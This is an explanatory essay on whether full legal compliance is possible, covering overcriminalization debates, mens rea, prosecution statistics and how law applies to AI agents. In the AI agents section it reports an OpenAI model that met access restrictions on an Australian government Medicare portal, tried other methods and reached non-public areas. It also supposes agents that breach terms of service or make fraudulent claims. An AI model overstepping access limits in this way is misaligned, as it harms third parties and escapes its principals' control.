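# Whether anyone can comply with all the law, and what that means for AI agents

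## What it means to comply with all applicable law

To comply with all applicable law means to break none of the legal rules that bind you. Companies promise this in contracts and require it of their staff, and it sounds like a minimal commitment. AI developers have begun to require it of their products too. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, notes that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models contain a rule to "[c]omply with applicable laws".

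People disagree about whether anyone can keep such a promise. In *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, an executive order of May 2025, President Trump called US federal regulations "far more than any citizen can possibly read, let alone fully understand". Some writers go further and conclude that everyone breaks the law without knowing it. Others reply that most people stay within the law most of the time without reading any of it, and that the number of rules proves little.

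Whether a law is applicable depends on who is acting, what they are doing, where, and in what role. For example, the rule against removing mattress tags, a standard American joke about excessive law, applies to sellers and not to consumers, who are nearly all of the people who own mattresses. *The Many Faces of Overcriminalization* (Beale 2005) uses the tag as an example of trivial conduct that the law treats as criminal, but adds in a footnote that consumers face no liability for removing it.

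### Kinds of legal rule

Criminal statutes are laws passed by a legislature that make some conduct an offence punishable by a fine or imprisonment. Shoplifting is a common example, and few people need to look up the law to know that it is illegal.

Regulations are rules that a government agency writes under powers from the legislature. Some carry criminal penalties, and these are much easier to break by accident. *Pets* (2012), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires visitors to American national parks to keep a dog on a leash of six feet or less unless it is crated, caged or otherwise confined. The National Park Service tells visitors that this limit also covers retractable leashes. According to *Where in a national park can I bring my service animal*, by the law firm Shouse Law Group, taking an animal onto federal land where it is not permitted can bring a fine and up to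 six months in jail.

Civil duties are duties to other people, who can sue for compensation or a court order if those duties are breached. Tort law covers wrongs such as carelessly driving into the car in front. Contract law covers broken agreements, such as when a customer stops paying for a gym membership halfway through its term. Copyright law covers copying without permission, such as when a shopkeeper puts a photographer's picture on the shop's website. It is debatable whether every such breach counts as lawbreaking. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that a duty to keep a contract was only a duty to pay damages for breaking it. On his view, someone who breaks a contract and pays the damages has done all that the law requires.

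Terms of service are the conditions a company sets for using its website or app, such as a ban on copying its pages with an automated program. No legislature votes on them, and the company can usually change them when it likes. If they bind a user at all, they generally do so as a contract. Counting them as "applicable law" makes the promise of full compliance much larger.

### Fault and notice

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, or mens rea, as well as a forbidden act. *Mens Rea Reform* (2016), a US Congressional Research Service briefing, defines mens rea as the mental state that the government must prove to secure a conviction. For example, someone who takes a stranger's umbrella believing it is her own has not stolen it.

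A mens rea requirement usually protects people who are mistaken about the facts of what they are doing, and gives much less protection to people who don't know the law. Someone who takes an umbrella she knows belongs to another person can't defend herself by saying she had never heard of the theft statute. There are exceptions, of which American tax crimes are the best known.

Strict liability offences apply whatever the actor's state of mind, so a lack of criminal intent offers no protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* describes them as a limited category that generally involves dangerous things such as explosives and toxic substances. The usual justification is that anyone who handles explosives ought to expect rules about them.

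That justification appeals to fair notice, the principle that people must be able to learn what the law forbids before the state punishes them. This is a weak requirement, since a published rule can satisfy it even if nobody has read the rule. Critics of American federal law want more. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mens Rea*, supporters of a default mental-state requirement argue that strict liability offences do not give fair notice, while opponents fear that a blanket requirement would let corporate wrongdoers escape prosecution. Both could be right, since the same rule may catch a confused tourist and a chemical company that deliberately avoided asking questions.

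### Four obstacles

People who call full compliance "infeasible" may mean any of four difficulties, and they often switch from one to another. The executive order, for example, says within two paragraphs that nobody can read the regulations, that nobody could fully understand them, and that only large corporations can afford the lawyers.

One difficulty is finding the rules. A dog owner cannot look up a leash rule if she does not suspect it exists. But she will probably learn of it at the park, without having to read the whole federal code. So the length of the code is a poor measure of how hard it is to find the rules that apply.

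Understanding the law is a separate problem. A person can have the right text and still not know what it requires, because it uses terms like "reasonable care" or "fair use". *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026), a survey of research on designing AI systems to follow the law, observes that rules in ordinary language are bound to be ambiguous, and that judges reduce the ambiguity case by case. Until a judge has ruled on a question, there may be no settled answer for even the best lawyer to find.

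Rules can also conflict. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a lawyer, who has obligations to her client, her firm and the legal system, and must act so that they do not conflict. Usually she can, because the law ranks many of these duties. The hard cases tend to involve more than one country. For example, an American court may order a company to hand over documents stored in a country that forbids their export. Unless one side grants an exemption, the company will break a rule whatever it does.

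Compliance can also be infeasible in the sense that it takes more time or money than it is worth, or more than the actor has. A bank can pay people to find and interpret the rules that govern it, but a man who sells sandwiches from a van usually cannot. This kind of infeasibility is a matter of degree, since he could in principle spend his evenings reading food regulations.

It matters which difficulty an argument relies on. Cheap legal search would help a great deal with finding rules and with cost, but less with ambiguity, and it would not help the company with two incompatible orders.

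### Full and reasonable compliance

Full compliance means breaking no applicable rule over a stated period. Reasonable compliance means taking enough care to find and follow the law to satisfy a court or regulator. A firm can take reasonable care and still break a rule, or take too little care and break none by luck. How much the two standards differ depends on the rule. They nearly coincide in negligence law, where the duty is itself to take reasonable care, and differ most under strict liability, where care is no defence.

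Federal prosecution policy in the United States has recently moved towards the reasonable standard. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2026) lists what the department considers before it prosecutes someone for breaking a regulation: the harm or risk, the offender's potential gain, any specialised knowledge or licence in the industry, and any evidence that the offender knew the conduct was unlawful. By these factors, a tourist with an eight-foot leash is a much weaker candidate for prosecution than a licensed explosives dealer who skips a storage rule.

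But the tourist has still broken the rule. These are factors for officials to weigh, and the executive order behind them states that it creates no right enforceable in court. A later administration could drop the policy. People who say that ordinary compliance is feasible often rely on this kind of forbearance, while people who say that full compliance is impossible often don't count it, so both can be right.

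### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose an actor has n duties over a year and keeps each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of breaking none is then p^n. With a thousand duties and p = 0.999, this is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, so the actor has about a 63% chance of breaking at least one. If the error rate falls to one in ten thousand, the chance of breaking none rises to 0.9999^1000, or about 0.90. Reaching 95% requires an error rate of no more than about one in 19,500.

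The thousand is only illustrative. The value of n should be the number of occasions on which the actor might really slip, not the number of rules in the code or a fixed share of them. The leash rule adds an occasion with every walk, while the law against bank robbery adds none for most people.

The assumption of independence is also false, because real errors share causes. An employer who wrongly treats a worker as self-employed may get tax, overtime and insurance wrong as a result. Suppose the same thousand duties, each kept with probability 0.999, fall into a hundred groups of ten, and the actor keeps or breaks each group as a whole. The chance of a clean year is now 0.999^100, or about 0.90 instead of 0.37, but the expected number of violations is still one a year. Fewer actors break any duty, but those who do break more of them on average. A study that counts the firms that broke any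 rule will therefore give a very different impression from one that counts violations, even when both cover the same conduct.

Dependence can also lower the chance of full compliance. If two duties conflict outright, the chance of keeping both is zero, whatever the formula gives. The calculation still shows that a clean record over many occasions requires an error rate far below what we would ordinarily call careful.

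### AI agents and their principals

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as using software, sending messages or buying things. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* explains that a chatbot returns text, while an agent has a goal and tools (such as a web browser or someone's login details), chooses its own steps, and adjusts them to what happens. This definition covers systems already in use. *Law-Following AI* uses a narrower one, under which an agent must be able to do anything at a computer that a human expert can.

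The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The term comes from the law governing employees and brokers, under which an agent has a duty to obey only lawful instructions. An AI agent's principal is not always obvious, because the user who typed the request, the business that deployed the system and the company that built it may all have given the agent instructions.

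Much of what AI agents do is legally ordinary. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up founder who hands the early work to three agents. One scrapes websites for market research and may breach their terms of service. Another searches patent databases for ideas and may infringe an inventor's rights. The third writes an investment pitch with glowing forecasts and may commit fraudulent misrepresentation. A human team could do all of this too, but the question of compliance differs for agents in a few respects.

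Which law applies depends partly on place. Kolt and colleagues note that the law that should govern an AI system could be that of the country where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, or where the people it affects live. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model, working on a research task about Australian spending on medicines, ran into access restrictions on a government portal for Medicare statistics. Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* reports that the model then tried other methods and got into areas that were not public. An American company's internal test had become a possible offence in Australia, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime.

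AI agents can act quickly and be copied, which affects how often violations happen and how many happen at once. An agent that takes a thousand actions a day, with an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of error each time, has about a 90% chance of getting through a day without an error and about a 5% chance of getting through a month. Copies of one model are also likely to share its mistakes. If a thousand human clerks each apply a rule once, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of misreading it, on average one of them will get it wrong. If a thousand copies of a model have the same chance of misreading the rule but all read it alike, there is a 99.9% chance of no violations and a 0.1% chance of a thousand.

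It is unsettled whether legal duties should bind AI agents themselves or only their principals. Existing law mostly places them on the principals. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an initiative under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos with Ministry of Justice support, published a statement on liability for harm from AI (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). Its premise, as the law firm Freshfields summarises it, is that under English law AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, a developer is more likely to be liable for harm the more its system can do without human input, though the firm expects that courts will have to settle who is liable.

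Crimes that require mens rea are hard to apply to the actions of AI agents. The Australian lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age, in *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, that an agent "cannot hold intent or knowledge at all", so a prosecutor would have to prove fault in the person or company that deployed it. That is very difficult when nobody there directed or foresaw what the agent did. An act that would be a crime if a human did it might therefore leave nobody criminally liable. Australia is now considering an offence that avoids this problem because it would depend on whether the company took reasonable steps to prevent the harm, which is a test of reasonable compliance.

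*Law-Following AI* proposes a larger change, in which the law would treat agents as "legal actors" with duties but not necessarily rights. It would also require designers to make agents refuse illegal orders, at least where the stakes are high, though the article does not call for agents to obey every law. Kolt and colleagues point out that designers can already build a system to follow the rules that would bind a human in its position, whether or not those rules legally bind the system.

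An "as if" reading of this kind seems unavoidable. If applicable law means the rules that bind the actor, and no rules bind an AI agent, then an agent told to comply with all applicable law complies whatever it does. The instruction has content only if it refers to the rules that bind the agent's principal, or to those that would bind a person who did the same thing. Someone still has to decide how to treat state of mind. *Law-Following AI* suggests that for many purposes it could be left out. On that approach, an agent complies with the law against obtaining property by false statements as long as it never makes one for that purpose, whatever it knows. This is workable but stricter than the law for humans, who may escape conviction for an honest mistake.

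## The view that full compliance is impossible

If an AI agent has to keep the rules that would bind a person in its place, it matters whether a person could keep them. Many American writers think a person could not, and the complaint is as old as the US Constitution. James Madison warned in *The Federalist 62*, a newspaper essay of February 1788, that electing lawmakers would do people little good "if the laws be so voluminous that they cannot be read". He argued that a law is supposed to guide action and can't do so if people barely know it. He also thought obscure law favours the rich, who can keep track of each new rule on trade or taxes and profit from it while everyone else is busy working.

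Madison was more worried about how often the law changed than about how much of it there was. He was arguing for a stable Senate because every state election replaced about half of the representatives, and the new ones kept rewriting the law. In the same sentence where he objects to voluminous laws, he goes on to complain that nobody who knows the law today can guess what it will be tomorrow. Modern admirers tend to leave that part out. *Counting the Code* (McLaughlin and Palagashvili 2023), a Mercatus Center brief, ends the quotation just before it. A more stable legislature would have addressed much of Madison's complaint, even if a great deal of law remained.

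The Harvard law professor Lon Fuller gave the complaint a theory in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He tells the story of a king named Rex who sets out to reform his country's law and discovers eight ways to fail:

1. He makes no general rules and decides each case as it comes.
2. He does not tell his subjects what the rules are.
3. He makes rules about what people have already done.
4. He writes rules that nobody can understand.
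5. He makes rules that contradict each other.
6. He demands things that people have no power to do.
7. He changes the rules so often that people cannot plan around them.
8. He announces one set of rules while his officials enforce another.

Fuller thought that total failure in any one of these ways leaves a country without a legal system, and that partial failure is a matter of degree. Having too many rules is not one of the failures he listed, but it can cause several of them. A rule buried among thousands of others may be effectively secret to the person it binds. More rules also mean more chances of contradiction, and someone bound by enough of them may be unable to follow them all. Officials who can't enforce every rule will enforce only some, so what they enforce will increasingly differ from the written law.

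Fuller's work only partly supports the view that compliance is impossible, though. He thought it would be foolish to teach every citizen every law that might apply to him, and noted that people often keep laws they have never read by copying others who know the law better. An apprentice electrician, for example, can wire a house legally by doing what the master electrician does. Fuller was much more troubled by strict criminal liability, which he discussed as a case of demanding the impossible.

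### The argument in steps

Defenders of the view put it in different ways, but most versions contain these steps:

1. There are more rules than anyone can learn. This is an empirical claim.
2. Many of the rules are vague, or apply to people with no guilty mind. What a particular rule requires is a legal question, and how many rules are like this is an empirical one.
3. Ignorance of the law is no excuse. This is a legal claim, and it is true with a few exceptions.
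4. So everyone breaks the law, mostly without knowing it. This is an empirical claim.
5. So officials choose whom to punish. This is also empirical, although the law gives officials the power to choose.

The weak point is the inference that everyone breaks the law. A person can be ignorant of a rule all her life and never break it, because she never does what it forbids. For example, Andy Biggs, the Arizona Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee hearing *Overreach* (2024), complained that federal regulations make it a crime to try to sell a quarantined zebra. Hardly anyone knows this rule or is in a position to break it.

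To show that people break rules they don't know about, the argument must also assume that those rules forbid things people ordinarily do. The leash rule in national parks does, but the zebra rule doesn't. Showing that a rule is vague doesn't prove that people break it either, since vagueness may only make it uncertain whether they have.

### More rules than anyone can learn

Rules can become too numerous even if every one is good. In *Mozart and the Red Queen*, the law professors Ruhl and Salzman (2003) imagine a kingdom whose ruler makes only perfect rules. Each rule is clear, worth the burden it imposes and free of special-interest influence, and all the subjects try hard to comply. But new problems keep arising, so the rules accumulate. Ruhl and Salzman argue that people in this kingdom would end up breaking the law in good faith.

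Their explanation divides compliance into three burdens. The information burden is finding out what a rule requires, and the effort burden is doing it. Both grow with the number of rules, but a firm can usually meet them by spending more. The system burden comes from how rules interact, and a firm may fail to meet it however much it spends. For example, a factory that installs equipment to clean its exhaust gases may produce a sludge that falls under hazardous waste rules.

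Doubling the number of rules may more than double the work of complying, because each pair of rules is a possible conflict and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of rules. A hundred rules make 4,950 pairs and two hundred make 19,900, though most of those pairs will never matter to anyone.

Ruhl and Salzman say that legislatures and agencies don't repeal old rules as fast as they write new ones, and that direct attempts to cull regulations have been "abject failures". The Mozart in their title comes from the film *Amadeus*, in which the emperor tells him that his opera has too many notes and Mozart asks which ones he should cut. Similarly, it is hard to justify removing any particular rule if each one looks worth having on its own. They conclude that cutting the number of rules cannot be the solution. They would prefer agencies to write different kinds of rules, with more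 use of markets, disclosure and performance targets.

Ruhl and Salzman use environmental law as their real-world example, and say that good-faith violations were part of their own experience in the private sector. They also cite a survey from the 1990s in which nearly 70% of corporate lawyers did not believe that absolute compliance was possible. Those lawyers knew the subject well, but the survey measured their opinions, and environmental law is unusually dense, so the result is weak evidence about whether a schoolteacher, for example, can comply with all the law.

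*Over Ruled* (2024), by the Supreme Court justice Neil Gorsuch and his former law clerk Janie Nitze, extends the argument to ordinary people, mostly by telling their stories. One is about a children's magician in Missouri who learned that he needed a federal licence for his rabbit when an inspector asked to see one after a show. The government later wanted him to write a disaster plan for the rabbit as well. His case supports the argument better than the zebra example does, because using a rabbit is normal for a magician. However, he could comply with the rule once he knew about it. Gorsuch and Nitze think, as Madison did, that too much law is hardest on people who can't afford help with it.

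### Innocent minds and vague statutes

Knowing the rules isn't always enough to comply with them, because people can break a rule without knowing where they are. *Rampant Criminal Laws Make Bullies and Tyrants Rejoice* (Sullum, 2019), a column for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, mentions prosecution for riding a snowmobile into a protected wilderness after getting lost in a storm.

It is unclear how common strict liability offences are. Biggs, citing a witness, told the 2024 hearing that half of the laws on nonviolent, non-drug offences lacked a mens rea requirement. But American courts often read a requirement of knowledge or intent into a statute that doesn't mention one, so counting such statutes will overstate the number of strict liability offences.

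The defence lawyer Harvey Silverglate is more concerned with vagueness. His book *Three Felonies a Day* (2009) describes federal prosecutions of doctors, bankers, politicians and other professionals who, he argues, had no fair way of knowing that their conduct was criminal.

One of Silverglate's examples is the case of Bradford Councilman, an executive at a company that listed rare books online and gave email accounts to book dealers. In 2001 federal prosecutors charged him under the wiretap law, which makes it a crime to intentionally intercept an electronic communication. Congress wrote that law for telephones and microphones in 1968 and extended it to email in 1986, when few people had ever sent an email. Mail servers copy and briefly store the messages they pass on. Silverglate objects that if copying a message this way counts as interception, the law covers the ordinary work of every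 email provider.

Councilman could hardly have found out in advance whether the law covered what he did, because judges were still disagreeing about it years later. The trial judge dismissed the charge because the messages were in storage on the company's computers, if only for an instant, and the definition of an electronic communication did not mention storage. Two of three appeal judges agreed. The full appeals court then overruled them and sent the case back for trial, and a jury acquitted Councilman in 2007.

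However, prosecutors alleged that Councilman did more than run a mail server. They said he had his staff copy messages that Amazon sent to the dealers, and that they read these messages to gain a commercial advantage. The wiretap law also has exceptions for what a provider does in the ordinary course of its business. The case is therefore good evidence that a professional can face years of prosecution under a law whose meaning even judges dispute, but not that all email providers were committing felonies.

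### Why officials end up choosing

Criminal law keeps getting broader even though it already covers much more than anyone wants to punish. *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* (Stuntz, 2001) attributes this to political incentives. Legislators gain from creating crimes because voters want them to respond to alarming events. For example, Congress made kidnapping a federal crime after the Lindbergh baby was abducted. Few legislators lose votes for making a crime too broad, since everyone expects prosecutors to ignore the trivial cases.

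Prosecutors benefit too, because a broad crime is easier to prove and several overlapping crimes give them more to bargain with. A defendant who risks twenty years on one charge may well plead guilty to another that carries two.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a good example of both incentives. Congress passed it after the Enron accounting scandal and made it a crime, punishable by up to twenty years in prison, to destroy any "record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation. Prosecutors later used it against John Yates, a Florida fisherman whose story Gorsuch and Nitze retell. An officer had told Yates to keep some undersized grouper as evidence, and a jury found that he had his crew throw them overboard. In 2015 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction under the act by five votes to four, because it did not think Congress meant "tangible object" to include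 fish. Justice Elena Kagan would have upheld the conviction, but she called the law overbroad and said it gave prosecutors too much leverage.

On the jury's view of the facts, Yates knew he was disobeying an officer, so his case doesn't show that people break the law unknowingly. It illustrates how much a prosecutor can do with a broad statute, which is also Stuntz's main concern. Stuntz calls prosecutors the system's "real lawmakers", and warns that anyone who reads a criminal code to find out what leads to prison "will be seriously misled". An essay in Law & Liberty quotes his later verdict that American criminal justice dispenses "the 'justice' of official discretion", which he thought too often meant discrimination.

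Stuntz's argument does not require everyone to be a criminal, because officials can choose whom to punish whenever many more people are guilty of something than officials have time to pursue. Traffic law is the clearest case. Sullum cites a Texas campaign group, according to which police in that state arrested more than 45,000 drivers in 2018 for the lowest class of misdemeanour. Fewer than 1% of traffic stops led to such an arrest. Sullum suspects that drivers who annoyed the police were more likely to be arrested. The figures can't confirm this, but they suggest that the police had a lot of choice about whom to arrest.

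Gorsuch made a similar point in a 2019 Supreme Court case, five years before *Over Ruled*. A man claimed that Alaska state troopers had arrested him because they disliked what he said. Most of the justices rejected his claim because the troopers had probable cause to arrest him for disorderly conduct. Gorsuch, dissenting in part, replied that criminal law now covers so much that "almost anyone can be arrested for something". He argued that if probable cause is enough to defeat such a claim, the police can use minor offences to punish people for their opinions.

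Members of both parties share this worry. At the 2024 hearing, Jerrold Nadler, the senior Democrat, agreed that there are too many federal crimes and that many are too broad. But he thought the people who had suffered most from them were "mostly Black, Brown, and poor", and he did not want the hearing to become an attack on the regulations that keep air and water clean.

### The "three felonies a day" figure

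Taken literally, the title of Silverglate's book, *Three Felonies a Day*, means that each person commits about 1,100 felonies a year. The economist David Henderson, writing on Econlib (2019), says he looked at every page of the book, skimming some, and found no support for the number. He thinks the book is excellent but the title is horrible. His own guess is closer to three felonies a month, though he offers no evidence for that either.

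A reader who commented on Henderson's post pointed out that the book's introduction is worded more carefully than its title. Silverglate writes there that it is "only a slight exaggeration" to say that the average busy professional probably commits several federal crimes a day without realising it. The Amazon description that Henderson quotes omits the words about exaggeration. Another reader noted that the claim is only about professionals. A hospital administrator handles far more regulated paperwork than a waiter and has many more chances to get it wrong.

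Later versions of the claim are bolder. McLaughlin and Palagashvili write that, by "one estimate", every American unknowingly commits three felonies a day, and they cite only Silverglate's book for this. McLaughlin testified at the 2024 hearing, where Biggs said in his opening statement to the House Judiciary Committee's crime subcommittee that "according to one study" the average American commits three felonies a day, not counting misdemeanours and civil violations. Biggs did not name the study. In *Do People Really Commit Three Felonies Per Day?*, an article for the legal website FindLaw, Fawbush says that no rigorous study supports the figure and calls it "more rhetorical than statistical".

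Defenders can reply that Silverglate's point, as Fawbush reads him, is that federal prosecutors can find something to charge against anyone they target. On that reading, he was not estimating how often people actually commit crimes, and his argument does not depend on it. Henderson particularly liked an early passage about a game prosecutors play with each other. The law professor Tim Wu had described such a game in *Slate* in 2007. Junior federal prosecutors in Manhattan would name someone famous, such as Mother Teresa, and compete to think of a crime to charge them with.

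This claim is more plausible, but the game doesn't prove it, since nobody had to persuade a judge or jury. Fawbush gives the example of sharing a Netflix password, which might violate an aggressive reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But courts have narrowed the act, and he says nobody has ever faced charges for sharing a personal streaming password.

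A fair test might be to take a random sample of people, go through a year of their records, and count how many a prosecutor could charge with something that a judge would let go to trial. We can't estimate that number from Silverglate's cases, because he picked them for being alarming. They do show that prosecution is a real danger for some professionals.

Exposure to prosecution is also different from breaking the law. Councilman was exposed for six years before a jury found him not guilty. If prosecutors could bring a plausible charge against almost anyone, nobody could make themselves safe from prosecution by being careful, which would be a serious fault in a legal system. But many of those people might still be complying with the law as a court would interpret it.

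## The view that ordinary compliance is feasible

Defenders of ordinary compliance argue that people rarely need to read all the law to follow it. Most rules bind only people in particular trades, who can learn them or pay for advice, and the rules that bind everyone mostly forbid things that people already think are wrong. Prosecutors seldom charge people who break obscure rules, and courts sometimes excuse those who could not have known about them. On this view, an ordinary person can stay within the law by behaving decently and asking questions before doing anything unusual.

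### Trades and their advisers

Klein and Grobey argue in *Debunking Claims of Over-Federalization of Criminal Law* (2012) that the number of American federal crimes does little harm. One of their reasons is that the crimes enforcing health, safety and environmental rules mostly apply to businesses and their senior officials. They think it is fair to expect them to know the rules. A chemical company, for example, has lawyers, and its managers ought to suspect that there is a law about pouring chemicals into a river.

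A small trader without a legal department may not need to read much law. A hairdresser learns the hygiene rules while training for her licence. A café owner can buy payroll software that works out the tax on her staff's wages, so she can leave reading the tax rules to its developers. Trade associations, insurers and inspectors also spread knowledge of the law.

This works badly for people who don't realise that the law regulates what they do. The magician in Gorsuch and Nitze's story had no reason to consult a lawyer about his rabbit. Klein and Grobey accept that the risk to such people is the critics' best argument.

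### Shared norms

Nobody has to look up the law against burglary to obey it. If the criminal law that binds everyone forbids only what people already think is seriously wrong, anyone who follows her conscience will obey it. The strength of this argument depends on how closely the law matches people's morals.

One reason to expect a match is that legislators answer to voters. The law professor Darryl Brown points out that American states have abolished many crimes as attitudes changed. He told UVA Today, a University of Virginia news service, that legislatures had repealed most laws criminalizing birth control, adultery, sodomy and other consensual sex before the Supreme Court stepped in. But Beale reported in 2005 that adultery was still a crime in about half of the states, and fornication or cohabitation in about a quarter.

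Brown (2007), in *Democracy and Decriminalization*, concludes that overcriminalization is "a negligible problem in the states", which do more than 90% of American criminal law enforcement. His 2006 draft, *Rethinking Overcriminalization*, had called it a modest problem. But he measures overcriminalization against what voters want, which doesn't show how easy the law is to obey, since most voters may want a speed limit that most of them break.

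Old laws that nobody supports can also survive because nobody enforces them. Brown argues in *Prosecutors and Overcriminalization* that the public would revolt if officials vigorously enforced every law. By leaving the outrageous laws alone, prosecutors keep them from becoming a political issue, and legislators have little reason to repeal them. An adulterer in one of Beale's states was therefore still breaking the criminal law, even though he was very unlikely to be prosecuted.

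Law and morals might also match because people learn from the law what is wrong. *Decriminalizing Condemnable Conduct* (2025) describes punishment as a way to announce and reinforce a norm, in the hope that people will internalise it. To internalise the norm this way, people presumably need some idea of what the law forbids.

### What people know about their own state's law

Darley, Robinson and Carlsmith (2001), in *The Ex Ante Function of the Criminal Law*, tested whether Americans know their own state's criminal law. They chose four issues on which, as they read the law, one or two states differed from the rest, so that they could compare people who lived under an unusual law with people who did not.

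The researchers emailed 700 employees of state universities in Texas, Wisconsin, North Dakota and South Dakota, and analysed the answers of 203. Each participant read four short stories. In one, a man hurrying to a film passes a badly injured mugging victim and doesn't call for help. For each story, participants first said what punishment, if any, they thought the person deserved, and then guessed what the punishment would be under their state's law. The table shows the share who expected their state to punish the person in each story.

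| Conduct in the story | Where the law is unusual | Expected punishment there | Expected punishment in the other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a mugging victim without calling for help | Wisconsin (a crime) | 36% | 39% |
| Not reporting a known felon | South Dakota (a crime) | 80% | 76% |
| Killing an attacker instead of safely driving away | North Dakota and Wisconsin (a crime) | 79% | 71% |
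| Killing a fleeing burglar to recover property | Texas (not a crime) | 49% | 77% |

If everyone knew the law, the first three rows would read 100% and 0%, and the last row 0% and 100%. Instead, living under the unusual law made almost no difference in the first three cases. Texans were less likely than others to expect punishment for killing the burglar, but about half still wrongly expected it under their own law. Darley and colleagues doubt that the Texans had learned their statute. They think Texans were already more lenient about shooting burglars and elected legislators who felt the same way. The gap between Texans and others disappeared when the researchers controlled for attitudes.

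People seem to have guessed the law from their own morals. In all four cases, the punishment participants thought right predicted the punishment they expected from the state. Living in a state for longer did not make their guesses more accurate, and education made little difference. There was also little sign that the law had shaped people's morals, since people in Wisconsin were no more inclined than others to punish the man who walked past the victim.

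This is evidence against the view that people know the law. The rules in the study concerned emergencies that anyone might face, and the participants were better educated than most people. Someone who guesses the law from her own morals also gets no warning when she is wrong.

But the study also supports the argument from shared norms, because it suggests how people obey laws they have never read. The researchers chose issues on which states disagree and left out crimes like murder because everyone would have known the answer, so the results don't show how often people misjudge the criminal law as a whole. Some of the errors were also harmless. Most people outside South Dakota wrongly thought they had to report a felon, and someone who overestimates what the law demands is unlikely to break it. The risky error was in Wisconsin, where 64% did not expect punishment for leaving the victim, though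 even they might have called an ambulance out of decency.

Darley and colleagues also searched newspapers from the state capitals and found no reports of trials under the three laws that imposed extra duties. They note that people who got the statute wrong may have been right about how their state applies it. The study was small, and only 29% of the people contacted took part, so it is better evidence about how people guess the law than about how often they are wrong.

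### What prosecutors charge

Federal prosecutors use a small part of federal criminal law. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Individuals by Type of Crime* covers 66,662 cases from the 2025 fiscal year. Four types of crime made up about 82% of them: immigration (37.7%), drugs (24.5%), firearms (12.1%), and fraud, theft and embezzlement (7.6%).

Federal cases were already concentrated in a few kinds of crime in 2011. Klein and Grobey found that drugs, immigration, fraud and weapons accounted for about 80% of federal defendants that year, and that prosecutors charged 48% of all defendants under just two statutes, one on dealing in drugs and one on re-entering the country after deportation. The mix changes with policy. In fiscal 2024, immigration made up only 29.7% of sentences, according to *Sentencing Commission Releases Preliminary FY24 Fourth Quarterly Data Report* (2024). The shares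 also depend on whether one counts sentences or prosecutions. TRAC's *Prosecutions for 2025*, which counts prosecutions, puts immigration at 53.1% and drugs at 13.4%.

Klein and Grobey attribute the pattern to prosecutors being short of time and not wanting to lose a case by testing an unfamiliar law. They list fewer than 750 statutes that prosecutors commonly use, while estimates of the number of federal crimes run to about 4,500. They found no prosecutions for misusing the image of Smokey Bear, a crime that critics of federal law often cite. The share of federal defendants charged with regulatory offences fell from 7% in 1980 to 2% in 2011. Only 32 people faced charges over hazardous waste in 2011, and the median prison sentence for environmental and food-and-drug offences was zero months in every year they checked.

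Federal law is also a small part of American criminal justice. Federal courts produced only 5% to 6% of the country's felony convictions between 1994 and 2006. Blondel's *The Structure of Criminal Federalism* describes federal enforcement as tiny and almost unchanged for a century, even though federal prosecutors could bring far more cases than they do.

These figures are good evidence that an ordinary American is unlikely to go to federal prison for breaking an obscure rule. They are much weaker evidence that she complies with the law, because we would expect few prosecutions whether nearly everyone obeyed the law or nearly everyone got away with breaking it. *Six Questions About Overcriminalization* says theorists need to clarify whether the problem lies in the law on the books or the law in action, and Klein and Grobey's figures are about the law in action.

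The sentencing figures also leave out the offences that people are most likely to commit by accident. Federal courts must report felonies and Class A misdemeanours to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, and these carry maximum sentences of more than six months in prison. Breaking the leash rule in a national park carries at most six months, so violations would not normally appear in the figures, however common they were. State courts handle far more minor cases than federal courts do. Smith's *Overfederalization* cites a count of more than 10 million misdemeanour prosecutions in state courts in 2006.

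Smith's main reply to Klein and Grobey is that prosecutors can use a law without prosecuting anyone. Counts of trials and convictions therefore leave out some enforcement. The federal government rarely indicts large companies, but between 2014 and 2016 it reached almost 70 settlements under threat of prosecution, which brought in roughly $12 billion.

### When ignorance of the law is an excuse

People who break a rule they could not have known about sometimes have a defence. Many federal statutes punish only those who act "knowingly" or "willfully", and the Supreme Court has occasionally read these words to require some knowledge of the law.

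In *Liparota v. United States* (1985), the owner of a Chicago sandwich shop bought food stamps from an undercover agent for less than their face value. The statute punished anyone who knowingly acquired food stamps in an unauthorised way. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew the purchase was unauthorised. It worried that the law would otherwise punish innocent people, such as a shopper who spent food stamps in a store that, unknown to her, charged food-stamp customers higher prices.

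*Cheek v. United States* (1991) concerned an airline pilot who stopped filing tax returns after activists taught him that wages are not income. The Supreme Court held that tax law is so complicated that an honest misunderstanding of it is a defence to a criminal charge, even if the misunderstanding is unreasonable. However, the pilot could not rely on his belief that the tax laws were unconstitutional, because someone who has reached that conclusion must know what the laws require. A second jury, which was free to doubt that his claimed misunderstanding was sincere, convicted him anyway.

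In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler who owed a casino $160,000 wanted to pay $100,000 of it in cash. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, so he went from bank to bank buying cheques for smaller amounts. He knew about the reporting rule, but said he didn't know that splitting up a payment to avoid it was a crime. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that prosecutors had to prove he knew it was a crime. Congress removed that requirement later that year.

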